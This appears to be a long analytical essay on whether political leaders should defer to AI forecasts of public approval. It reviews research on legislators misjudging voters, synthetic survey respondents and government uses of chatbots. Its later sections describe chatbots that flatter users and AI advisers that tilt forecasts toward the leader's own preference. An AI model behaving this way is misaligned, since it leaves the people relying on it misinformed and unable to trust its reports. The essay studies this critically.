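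The politicians could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, and their guesses rose steadily with actual support, but the guesses were too low or too high almost everywhere. Such an error does harm only when it makes a majority look like a minority. If legislators underestimate support for a policy by *e* points, they will mistake the majority's view wherever true support lies between 50% and 50 + *e*. An error of 7 points, as on same-sex marriage, therefore matters only in districts with support between 50% and 57%, while an error of 36 points matters in every district between 50% and 86%.

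Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians are misled by the people they hear from. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted the office of their member of the US House, and Republicans were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party. The gap didn't exist in earlier decades, and politicians then don't seem to have made the same one-sided errors. The bias could therefore shrink or change direction when different people start contacting politicians, so adding a fixed number of points wouldn't correct it permanently.

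Contact from constituents can't fully explain why politicians misread the public, because people who don't represent anyone misread it too. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Alexander Furnas found that unelected insiders, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures, overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

### Handing over the figures

If politicians misjudge voters by mistake, accurate figures should change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this in New Mexico. In summer 2008, the governor called a special session of the legislature to consider, among other things, returning a budget surplus to taxpayers as a one-off rebate. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's proposals and sent each district's results to a randomly chosen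 half of the legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

Because the legislators who received the figures were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that the figures caused the difference. But the experiment covered only one session in one small state, whose legislature has 112 seats, so the result rests on a few dozen people in each group. Some legislators in the other half may also have heard the figures from colleagues. Coppock reanalysed the experiment to see whether the information had spread, but later issued a correction saying that the experiment was too small to detect this.

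Nine years after Butler and Nickerson published, Kalla and Porter (2020) reported a larger project in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 state legislators to use a free website showing what people in their districts thought. Only 11% looked at it in the first of two experiments, despite several emails and a round of phone calls, and 2.3% did in the second. Legislators who looked were no better at estimating their constituents' opinions afterwards.

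The low take-up is solid evidence, but the finding that the website taught legislators nothing is weaker. In the first experiment, fewer than 60 people, about a fifth of those who had logged in, answered the follow-up survey. Their estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average, as were those of legislators who had seen no figures for the issue, but the group was too small to rule out an improvement of up to a third. Most legislators in the survey said they would use polling to follow their constituents more than to change their minds. They may have meant it, but few of their colleagues had looked at the website.

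Hager and Hilbig's *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* studies a government that commissioned its own opinion research. Germany's federal press office spent about €2 million a year on it for Chancellor Angela Merkel and her cabinet. Malte Spitz, a Green Party politician, sued for access, but the government would only let him copy the reports by hand. He and two journalists copied 125 of them, more than 10,000 pages in all.

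Hager and Hilbig compared these reports with over 20,000 speeches, press releases and articles by members of the government. They looked at what ministers said just before and after each report arrived, since the exact day depended on slow official procedures and had little to do with events. After a report arrived, ministers' language became more like the report's, by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their positions moved towards the majority's by 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Both effects are small. The first is only twice its standard error, and the second is a thirtieth of the scale's length.

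Ministers changed their position on obscure topics that the report covered, but on prominent ones they talked more and kept their position. Hager and Hilbig think that a minister who reverses a well-known view risks looking unprincipled, while one who shifts on an obscure question may win a few votes without losing anything.

That would also help explain why the two American experiments came out so differently. The New Mexico legislators got figures on bills they were about to vote on, and few of them would have built a career on a one-off rebate. Kalla and Porter's website covered guns, abortion and immigration, on which legislators have usually taken a side long before, and no vote was imminent. The researchers also delivered the New Mexico figures directly, whereas legislators needed a password to use the website. Any of these differences might matter, and nobody has varied them one at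 a time.

Matsusaka (2025) offers another reason why information about voters' wishes may have little effect. He compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums, so he did not have to infer what people wanted from polls. His results generally support theories in which voters are represented because they elect people who already think as they do. If he is right, a better forecast would be most useful to the minority of legislators who are undecided.

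Deference would therefore probably begin with small decisions. A president with strong views on abortion won't let an AI adviser decide that question, but might let it choose between ways of spending a modest surplus. Maskin and Tirole expected pandering to be worst on decisions that leaders don't expect to be remembered for, and the behavior of the German ministers and New Mexico legislators fits that prediction. Voters are also likely to know little about the policies they are approving in these decisions.

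### Whose opinion counts

All of this treats a district or a country as having one opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked whose opinion the US government follows. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a possible policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population.

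Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion had an estimated effect on policy of nearly zero (0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent) once they controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, though it seemed to predict policy quite well when looked at alone. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured.

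Druckman and Jacobs mention two other studies with similar findings. In one, US senators' votes followed the opinions of affluent constituents much more than those of poor ones. In the other, business leaders had the most influence on foreign policy, and the general public had no significant effect.

Critics of Gilens and Page point out that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell statistically which group the government is following. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations and found that Gilens and Page's method can greatly underestimate the influence of the middle. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, counted how often each group got what it wanted. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they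 disagreed, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

That is close to an even split, and it makes talk of an American oligarchy look exaggerated. But counting majorities ignores how far apart the groups are. It treats a question that 49% of one group and 51% of the other favour the same as one on which they differ by 40 points. Gilens and Page also reply that a group which gets its way only because it agrees with a more powerful one has "democracy by coincidence", and would lose out as soon as the two disagreed. How much influence the middle has is still disputed. The critics have shown that the estimate of almost no influence is fragile, but they haven't shown that everyone has equal influence.

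In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) asked how often state governments do what most of their residents want, regardless of income. They estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. Policy was highly responsive, meaning that a state was more likely to have a policy the more its residents supported it. Yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

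Both can be true, just as politicians can rank districts correctly and still misjudge most of them. Suppose states adopt a policy only when support passes 70%. Policy then responds to opinion, but every state with support between 50% and 70% goes against its majority. Lax and Phillips found that policy also overreacts to a state's general ideology, so policy in liberal states tends to be more liberal than voters want, and policy in conservative states more conservative. Policy matched opinion better on issues that got more public attention.

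### Correcting leaders who misjudge the public

The strongest case for approval forecasts comes from these failures. Leaders already forecast approval from phone calls, activists, donors and their own convictions. A system that gave every resident's opinion the same weight could correct these forecasts, and people who never write to a politician would gain most.

The gain from more accurate forecasts could be large. Suppose support for a policy is spread evenly between 50% and 90% across 100 districts, and every legislator wants to follow the majority. If they all underestimate support by 20 points, about half will vote against their own constituents. If an AI forecast cuts the error to 5 points, only about one in eight will. This improvement doesn't require any of them to pander. A legislator who opposes background checks only because they think their district does would vote differently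 after learning that the district supports them.

This assumes that the forecast is better than the legislator's guess, which depends on how well AI systems imitate voters. It also assumes that legislators want to follow the majority and will look at the figures. About nine in ten of the legislators Kalla and Porter invited to look didn't. Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting them didn't change their opinions. A leader who does look may still ask about the wrong people. For example, an adviser set to maximize approval among Republican primary voters might well have recommended impeaching Clinton.

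Correcting a misjudgement is also different from deferring. Every politician in these studies was free to ignore the figures, and most did something between ignoring them and following them fully. None had agreed to adopt the most popular option. The figures also described current opinion, whereas an approval-maximizing adviser would forecast opinion after the decision. A shift of a thirtieth of a scale among ministers who read a report is therefore weak evidence of how a leader who no longer weighs reports would act.

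The researchers also did not record which policy each legislator thought was right before the poll results arrived. A New Mexico legislator who read that the district wanted the rebate and then voted for it may have opposed it and given in. Another may have had no firm view and taken the poll as a sign that people needed the money. Butler and Nickerson would count both as voting with their constituents, but only the first would have pandered.

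A future experiment could test whether approval forecasts inform legislators or tempt them to pander. Before a vote, researchers could ask legislators which option they think would serve their district better and how sure they are, then show a random half an approval forecast. If those who switched had mostly been unsure, the forecast would have served as information. If legislators who had been 90% sure the levy was better voted for the rebate, the forecast would have tempted them to vote against their own judgment.

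## How well can AI predict what the public will approve?

The state legislators in Kalla and Porter's survey misjudged their constituents' opinions by about 18 percentage points on average, so an AI system wouldn't need to be very accurate to improve on their guesses. A popular forecasting method uses synthetic respondents, language models prompted to answer a survey as a particular person or type of person would. On a few heavily polled questions, they now match poll results about as closely as a repeat poll would. They are much less reliable on the questions a government is likely to ask before it chooses a policy.

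### Building a synthetic respondent

Much of this work began with *Out of One, Many*, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of people in American election surveys between 2012 and 2020, then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 how each of them would vote. The answers matched people's real choices 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* GPT-3 was trained after the 2012 and 2016 elections but before the 2020 election, so its training data could have included the two earlier results.

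Pollsters have a practical reason to be interested in synthetic respondents, because only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when called or texted. By 2026 Gallup was researching the technique and other companies had launched products based on it. These companies often call synthetic respondents "digital twins", although strictly a twin should copy one real person.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe how they built a system called THESEUS. They published the study with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with artificial respondents.

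They started by building profiles of 1,000 adult citizens drawn from US census data, which gave each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. The census doesn't record party or past votes, so they estimated these from about 15,000 interviews with real people. One profile describes a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with a high school diploma or less and a household income under $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who didn't vote in 2024 and gets his news from television.

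The researchers presented this profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the record of an earlier interview. They told the model to answer as that person, reasoning step by step from the person's party and ideology to their likely view on each issue. Some of the realism came from the researchers, who specified in the prompt how often people should say "don't know", such as 18% to 35% of the time on obscure policies.

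For each person, GPT-5.4 gave every possible answer a probability, so that someone might be 65% likely to approve of the president, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to have no opinion. The researchers then weighted the 1,000 sets of answers to match the country's population and politics, as pollsters do with real respondents, and added them up.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Morris and colleagues compared THESEUS with real survey results on 16 questions. Its average error was 6.6 percentage points, but this varied greatly:

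| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of President Trump? | 2.1 |
| Should immigration be easier for high-skill workers? | 4.1 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should the government provide health insurance for all? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should Congress cut social spending, borrow more or raise taxes? | 11.0 |
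| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what chance alone would produce if a pollster repeated a survey of 1,000 people. But the questions behind them are also the easiest to predict, because party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers, and language models have learned from thousands of published polls about Trump. A leader who wants to know the president's approval rating can read those polls directly.

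Opinion on the Venezuela strike was harder to predict because the strike happened after GPT-5.4's training ended. The budget question was harder because it asked people to choose between things they might never have weighed against each other. The choice between the rebate and the levy has the same difficulty, and it would also be a new question about a local river, with no obvious Democratic or Republican answer.

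An error of several points may not matter if the forecast still puts the most popular policy first, but some forecasts get the order wrong. In an earlier and simpler test, Morris and colleagues asked whether the government should limit local zoning rules so builders could build more homes. Almost none of the synthetic respondents said "don't know", and they put the less popular option ahead, so a leader who deferred to that forecast would have chosen the wrong policy.

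The researchers tried several ways to improve THESEUS. Making the model reason step by step helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 made almost no difference, because a larger sample reduces only random error and most of this error was systematic. Combining GPT with Claude didn't help either. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because every synthetic respondent moved towards the national picture in the news.

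Verasight has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason for caution, but the study doesn't seem designed to make the method fail. The researchers published their prompts, tried to build the strongest version they could, and called the method's results on the two easiest questions "genuinely impressive". Other companies may have better systems.

The Pew Research Center, a non-profit, came to a similar view in September 2026 after comparing digital twins with the kind of high-quality polling it conducts. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the same project, adds that they made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in the answer, since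 it believes that "speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion". Even so, two organisations using separate tests found the same general weakness.

### The 2026 Senate races

Predicting an election before it happens is a fairer test, because the model can't have learned the result in training. Five weeks before the US elections of November 2026, Verasight used GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, to forecast 14 competitive Senate races. It created 1,000 synthetic voters per state and afterwards compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day:

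| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average bias towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses. Much of it came from each method's tendency to err in the same direction across races. Without that tendency, the gap would have been smaller, with errors of about 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls. The polls also did poorly that year. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

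A national swing affects all 14 races held on the same day, so they are not independent tests. The results suggest that synthetic voters did somewhat worse than polls in 2026, but they can't establish how large the gap would usually be. Verasight considers elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for the method because a voter's party is such a strong predictor of their vote. Few policy questions have a predictor that strong.

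Polls are a high standard, however. A state legislator usually has no poll of the district and has to guess. THESEUS's average error was 6.6 points, far less than the 18 points by which the legislators in Kalla and Porter's study were wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the legislators were estimating opinion in a single district and on different issues. But a legislator with no money for polling might well learn something from synthetic respondents, at least about issues that pollsters have covered elsewhere.

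### The best results so far

Some systems do better after training on survey results. *Out of One, Many* used only prompts, but *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on past surveys. Its error is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the simulated result to match the real one. On unseen questions from survey series included in its training, the model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national figure.

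The European model also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model. General-purpose models did well in the same study. On a set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% after seeing a few examples, compared with 4.7% for the specialised model. These figures are much more encouraging than Verasight's, although the two studies used different questions and measured error differently.

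Long interviews can help too. The same paper cites agents built from interviews with real people. These agents matched the people's answers to a large American survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would get 68% right, which is impressive given how often people change their answers.

Other studies of individual twins are less favourable. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five systematic distortions. The title of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) suggests that a simulation can still get the totals right. This can happen if it mistakes as many supporters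 for opponents as opponents for supporters.

An AI simulation could correctly estimate that 60% of the public supports a rebate but be wrong about who supports it. That error may not matter to a leader who wants only the current total, but it matters more to one who wants to know how people will react to a change, because the reaction depends on who holds which view and why. For example, the simulation could misjudge what would happen if the rebate went only to households with children.

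### Comparing a policy with one nobody will try

All the tests so far concern levels of opinion, such as how many people approve of the president or support a policy. An approval-maximizing adviser instead has to forecast the difference between approval after the rebate and approval after the levy, and the government will adopt only one of the two policies.

The difference in approval between two policies can be easier to forecast than the approval each would receive. If the adviser overestimates approval by 8 points under both policies, the errors cancel out and it still ranks them correctly. But if the two errors are unrelated, the forecast of the difference is less accurate than either forecast alone. When each forecast has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is about 1.4σ with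 no correlation and about 0.6σ with a correlation of 0.8.

In the earlier forecasts for the river towns, the rebate led the levy by about 6 points at the election. The table gives the chance that the adviser puts the rebate ahead, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve and have no overall bias. This chance is the forecast accuracy, f, in the earlier calculations.

| Average error in each forecast | Correct ranking if the errors are unrelated | Correct ranking if their correlation is 0.8 |
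|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 95% | More than 99% |
| 7 points | 69% | 86% |
| 11 points | 62% | 75% |

The three rows roughly match THESEUS's errors on presidential approval, on its questions overall, and on the budget trade-off. Its tests don't show the correlation, because they didn't cover how the same people would respond under two different policies.

Many decisions also move approval by much less than 6 points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that even a tenfold rise in disaster relief gained the president's party less than one point of the vote. If the true gap between two policies were 1 point, even an adviser with an average error of 2 points would rank them correctly only about 61% of the time, assuming the errors in its two forecasts were unrelated. An adviser could therefore predict a leader's approval rating very well and still be little help in identifying which policy would raise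 it.

Experiments with website headlines offer some evidence about how well AI predicts the effects of changes in wording. Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and recorded how often they clicked, so researchers can measure how much each change affected clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites one study in which language models' unadjusted answers recovered only 39% of the measured effect, and another in which simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting headlines. If models can err in either direction, multiplying every predicted effect by the same number won't correct them. Adjusting the models' answers with real data may work better, and the first study sets out conditions under which this adjustment would recover the true effect.

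Simulating more people doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. In another study that the paper cites, a panel of ten simulated readers ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt describing a generic reader. The paper also reports that simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy a product. An adviser with the same flaw might underestimate opposition to the levy more than to the rebate, because more people object to paying a new charge. It might then mistakenly recommend the levy, and the leader would discover the opposition only after announcing the policy.

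Predicting a policy's effect on public approval is harder than predicting clicks. Upworthy could test thousands of headlines within hours, but a country can't charge a levy to a random half of its citizens and wait eighteen months to see how they vote. A government could describe the levy to one random group of real people and the rebate to another, then compare their reactions. That would measure the difference in first impressions quite well, but not what people would think after paying the levy for a year, or after an opposition party had spent that year attacking it.

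Past policies are an imperfect guide because governments didn't choose them at random. For example, California's voters backed flood control the year after Hurricane Katrina, when floods were on people's minds. An AI adviser trained mostly on cases like this would overestimate how popular flood levies usually are. It would have few examples from dry years, because governments tended not to propose levies when they expected them to be unpopular.

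Experience would correct some of the adviser's mistakes but not others. If it overestimated approval of the levy, the leader would impose the levy, approval would fall short of the forecast, and developers could adjust the system. If it underestimated approval, the leader would pay the rebate instead, and nobody would find out how much the public would have approved of the levy. Over time, the remaining mistakes would mostly be underestimates of approval for policies that no leader had tried. The adviser's record could still look excellent, because people could check its forecasts only for policies it had recommended.

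### Whose opinion the forecasts get wrong

A forecast can be much less accurate for particular groups than for the whole population. THESEUS was off by 6.6 points for the whole population, but by 10.4 points among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. It made both parties look more evenly split than they are. Some of these errors cancelled out in the national total, which made the national error smaller.

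The Senate forecasts had a similar problem. Most differences between groups of synthetic voters were in the right direction but too small. The largest errors were among young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Verasight describes these voters as lacking a firm partisan anchor. A forecaster that relies on party therefore has little information for predicting their views, yet they are often the people a leader in a close race most wants to understand.

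Pew found the opposite error: its synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. The study prompted three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared the answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models made group differences too small on some topics and too large on others. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model or topic might increase the error on another.

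Ratto also found that the models were less accurate than a much simpler method, which ignored the groups and predicted the survey's average answer for everyone. This isn't true of every system, since the European model did better than the national figure. That model had learned from survey results, whereas Ratto gave the models only a description of the person. Before relying on a forecast for a particular group, a government should at least check against real survey data that the forecast is more accurate than the average.

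The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models' answers did not reflect real differences in people's experience, such as their access to services. Ratto warns that this could do significant harm if governments use simulated groups to design policy.

This weakens the case for using approval forecasts to help people who never write to a politician. Giving everyone's opinion equal weight helps only if the system represents those opinions correctly. If it fills in poorer residents' views with something close to the average, the leader may feel well informed about those residents without having heard from any of them.

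Suppose a quarter of voters are low-income households beside the river, and 70% of them would approve of the government if it raised the levy, because they can't afford to repair a flooded home. Among everyone else, 44% would approve. Total approval would be 50.5%, but an adviser that assumed the river households were like everyone else would forecast 44%, which is 6.5 points too low. If the alternative were a rebate that 48% would approve of, the adviser would recommend the rebate. A leader who followed that advice would choose the less popular policy and leave the river households to flood.

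## Do leaders who consult AI hear the public or themselves?

Romania's ION collected messages from real citizens rather than simulating their views. Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă presented it to his cabinet on 1 March 2023 as a full-length mirror that spoke and displayed text. People could send it messages through a website or social media, or leave them at the mirror in person. It also scanned social media for public concerns, according to the OECD's *ION* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies. Software then identified the main topics and whether people sounded pleased or unhappy about them.

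The government planned to use ION's results to guide policy, but not to defer to them. Khatsenkova reports in *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser* that Nicu Sebe, the project's research coordinator, didn't expect the prime minister always to follow its output, which he called "more like a suggestion". ION also reported current opinion and did not forecast approval, so a prime minister who wanted to follow it would still have had to work out which policy would satisfy the people complaining.

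Those people had chosen to get in touch, like the constituents who phone American legislators, so they were not a cross-section of Romania. RFE/RL's *Romania's AI Political Adviser Is Already In Hot Water* reported that about 150,000 people had visited the website within a week or so, which is less than 1% of the population. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that ION would amplify people who post often, and other experts worried about bots. In Poland, fake accounts had recently made it look as if there was massive opposition to Ukrainian refugees. Shrishak thought the government might use ION to get feedback on existing policies, but not to shape new ones. That feedback would at least draw on people's experience of a policy, though the same people would do most of the posting.

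Ciucă left office that June. In September 2025 the OECD's catalogue still listed ION as active and non-binding, but named no decision that ION had influenced.

### Grok and Venezuela

President Trump's reported use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, comes closer to asking for an approval forecast. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* article reporting that Trump spent hours at an Oval Office meeting in December 2025 asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok described Maduro as deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

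This forecast was about Venezuelans, who don't vote in American elections, so pleasing them could not directly help Trump's party. An adviser trying to maximize approval would have forecast what Americans would think. The article also does not show that Trump deferred to Grok. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the article does not say that Grok's answer changed his mind.

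The success of the forecast was weak evidence that Grok is good at forecasting. Maduro was well known to be unpopular, and "many" people would celebrate the fall of almost any president. Some of those celebrating were also exiles in the United States, who are a poor guide to opinion in Venezuela. Suppose Trump had thought Grok was equally likely to be weighing the evidence or telling him what he hoped to hear. He should still have thought so after the celebrations, because Grok would have predicted them in either case. He would have learned more if Grok had correctly predicted something he didn't want to hear.

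On 28 October 2026, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote to ask Trump whether he was using Grok to help carry out his duties, and told him that the law required him to preserve the prompts and answers. The letter comes from his political opponents and is polemical in parts, but it raises the possibility that a leader who consults AI will hear the views of its owner rather than the public's or their own. It says that Musk altered Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" answers, and that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. A smaller change, such as one that made the owner's favourite policy look two points more popular, would be much harder to notice.

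The letter also cites a CNN report about a Chinese ship that the US military was preparing to intercept. Officials discovered in time that an intelligence report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. They could check the chatbot's claim before acting, but nobody can check a forecast of how people will react to a decision until the leader has made it.

Some leaders describe a more limited use. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, including whether he should think the complete opposite. This is a light form of reliance if the leader has already formed an opinion. Swedish legislators' use of AI was also being debated by October 2026, and Sandle (2026), in *AI arrives in Parliament*, expected similar debates in Canada and elsewhere.

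It is harder to find out how politicians use AI in private. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* focuses on government officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, because transparency rules often reveal more about them than about politicians and advisers outside government. Party and campaign offices, which probably have the most use for approval forecasts, are therefore among the hardest to study.

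### When the adviser pleases its user

An approval-maximizing adviser looks for the policy the public will like, but the chatbots leaders actually use come from companies that need users to like the chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that making a chatbot agreeable is one way to win users over, and that well-written sycophantic answers sometimes do this better than correct ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot much too agreeable. One user reported that after an hour of talking, it began insisting they were a divine messenger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

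A leader might eventually have a more personal AI system. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects one built around the Oval Office. If developers trained such a model on one president's reactions, the training would favor answers that pleased only that president.

Some flattery would do little harm to policy. If a chatbot tells a leader that voters will love them whatever they do, it raises the approval forecasts for the rebate and the levy equally, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the chatbot detects which policy the leader prefers and exaggerates its likely approval. In the extreme case, the chatbot always reports that the leader's preferred policy is the popular one, and a leader who deferred to it would unknowingly follow their own preference.

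In Maskin and Tirole's model, the damage depends on whether the leader is congruent. The table shows how often a leader who defers would choose the right policy, if seven in ten officials are congruent:

| Leader | Accurate forecast, p = 0.6 | Accurate forecast, p = 0.8 | Forecast that echoes the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Non-congruent | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 80% | 70% |

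An AI that echoes a leader's own views can therefore prevent pandering by accident. If a conscientious leader thinks the levy is right, the AI forecasts that voters agree, and the leader raises it. But the echo also removes the main benefit of deference, which was to restrain officials who don't share the voters' interests. If an official wants to give the surplus to a friend's construction company, the AI forecasts that voters would approve of that as well.

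When p is 0.6, leaders of either kind who follow an echo would choose the unpopular policy 46% of the time while believing it was popular. An ordinary poll would soon expose the mistake, but perhaps only after the leader had announced the policy and would be embarrassed to retreat.

### Why a clever user still learns less

An AI that partly echoes a leader's views is harder to deal with than one that only repeats them, which would be easy to spot. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI's objective includes pleasing its user as well as being accurate, and even a user who corrects for the resulting bias learns less than they would without it.

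An example with made-up figures shows why. Suppose a leader hopes that 60% of voters will approve of the levy, and the AI forecasts the average of the true figure and the hoped-for 60%. If true approval is 40%, the AI forecasts 50%. If true approval is 50%, it forecasts 55%. The forecast rises by only five points when true approval is ten points higher.

A leader who knows about the tilt can undo it by doubling the forecast's distance from 60%, which turns 50% back into 40%. But if the AI answers in words such as "fairly popular", the leader may be able to translate them into a percentage only to within four points, and doubling the distance doubles that error to eight. The correction removes the flattery but leaves the leader with a less precise estimate than an untilted forecast would have given.

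Users who underestimate the tilt do worse because they mistake accommodation for information. Egorov and Sonin find that these users' political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts, which can polarize and radicalize them. Two ministers who disagreed about the levy could consult the same adviser and both become more certain that the public agreed with them.

In the model, better-informed people get better advice, perhaps because flattery works only if the user believes it. A minister who has just read a poll putting approval at 40% will mostly disregard a forecast of 50%, so an AI that exaggerated would lose accuracy and hardly please the minister. A minister with no poll would be easier to please. Officials who can't afford polling would therefore get the most biased forecasts, which is a problem for the strongest argument for approval forecasts, that they would help those same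 officials.

More sophisticated users interpret an AI's advice better, but their sophistication can also make the advice worse. Perhaps the AI has to exaggerate good news more to have the same effect on users who discount it.

Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when a person's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. This differs from the familiar idea of an echo chamber, in which the main danger is to people who already believe what they want to believe. In the model, a leader who wants to raise the levy but suspects that voters will hate it has more reason to ask the AI, and is more vulnerable to its flattery, than a leader who is already sure that voters like it. Flattery can do little to change the second leader's belief.

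Long conversations may be riskier still. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence and finds that even this user can become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. In Trump's reported session with Grok, the question about Venezuela was one of many over several hours.

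Both models describe individuals, so applying them to leaders is an inference. Leaders have pollsters and staff, which should make them better informed than most users. They also have unusually strong preferences about what the public thinks. Those preferences are often on the public record, so a chatbot wouldn't have to guess them.

A leader's office could test whether an AI tilts its forecasts toward the user's views without knowing the true state of opinion. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how strongly an AI responds to the facts. In the simplest version, one aide could ask about the levy as a supporter and another as an opponent. If the AI forecast 52% approval for one and 44% for the other, the eight-point gap could not come from public opinion, which was the same both times.

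### What human advisers leave out

Advisers may tell a leader what the leader wants to hear for reasons other than flattery. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed that even an adviser who shares all of the leader's goals may hide the truth so that the leader will believe them next time.

Suppose 80% of aides are honest, and the other 20% always recommend the levy because construction firms pay them to. An honest aide's evidence favours the levy half the time. If honest aides report their evidence, a leader who hears "levy" should lower the probability that the aide is honest from 80% to 67%. A leader who hears "rebate" can be certain the aide is honest. An honest aide who expects more important decisions later therefore has a reason to recommend the rebate now, even when the evidence favours the levy. In Morris's model, if the adviser cares enough about reputation,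 the leader learns nothing from the advice.

Although a chatbot has no career to protect, the company that makes it does have a reputation to protect. If customers suspect the company of political bias, it could train the chatbot to avoid any answer that would confirm the suspicion, including some accurate ones.

*Pandering to Persuade* (2013), by Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, considers an adviser who agrees with the leader about which project is best but always wants the leader to choose a project rather than none. Suppose a flood agency is advising a leader who can build an upstream reservoir, build a barrier in the town centre, or pay the rebate instead. The rebate is worth 5 to the leader and nothing to the agency. The reservoir is worth 4. The barrier is worth either 10 or 2, with equal probability, and only the agency knows which.

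When the barrier is worth 2, the agency would prefer to recommend the reservoir, but the leader would then pay the rebate, because the rebate is worth 5 and the reservoir is worth 4. The agency therefore recommends the barrier every time. The leader accepts because the barrier is worth 6 on average, and sometimes ends up with the worst of the three options. If the leader could promise to build whatever the agency recommended, the agency would choose the better project each time, and the average would rise to 7.

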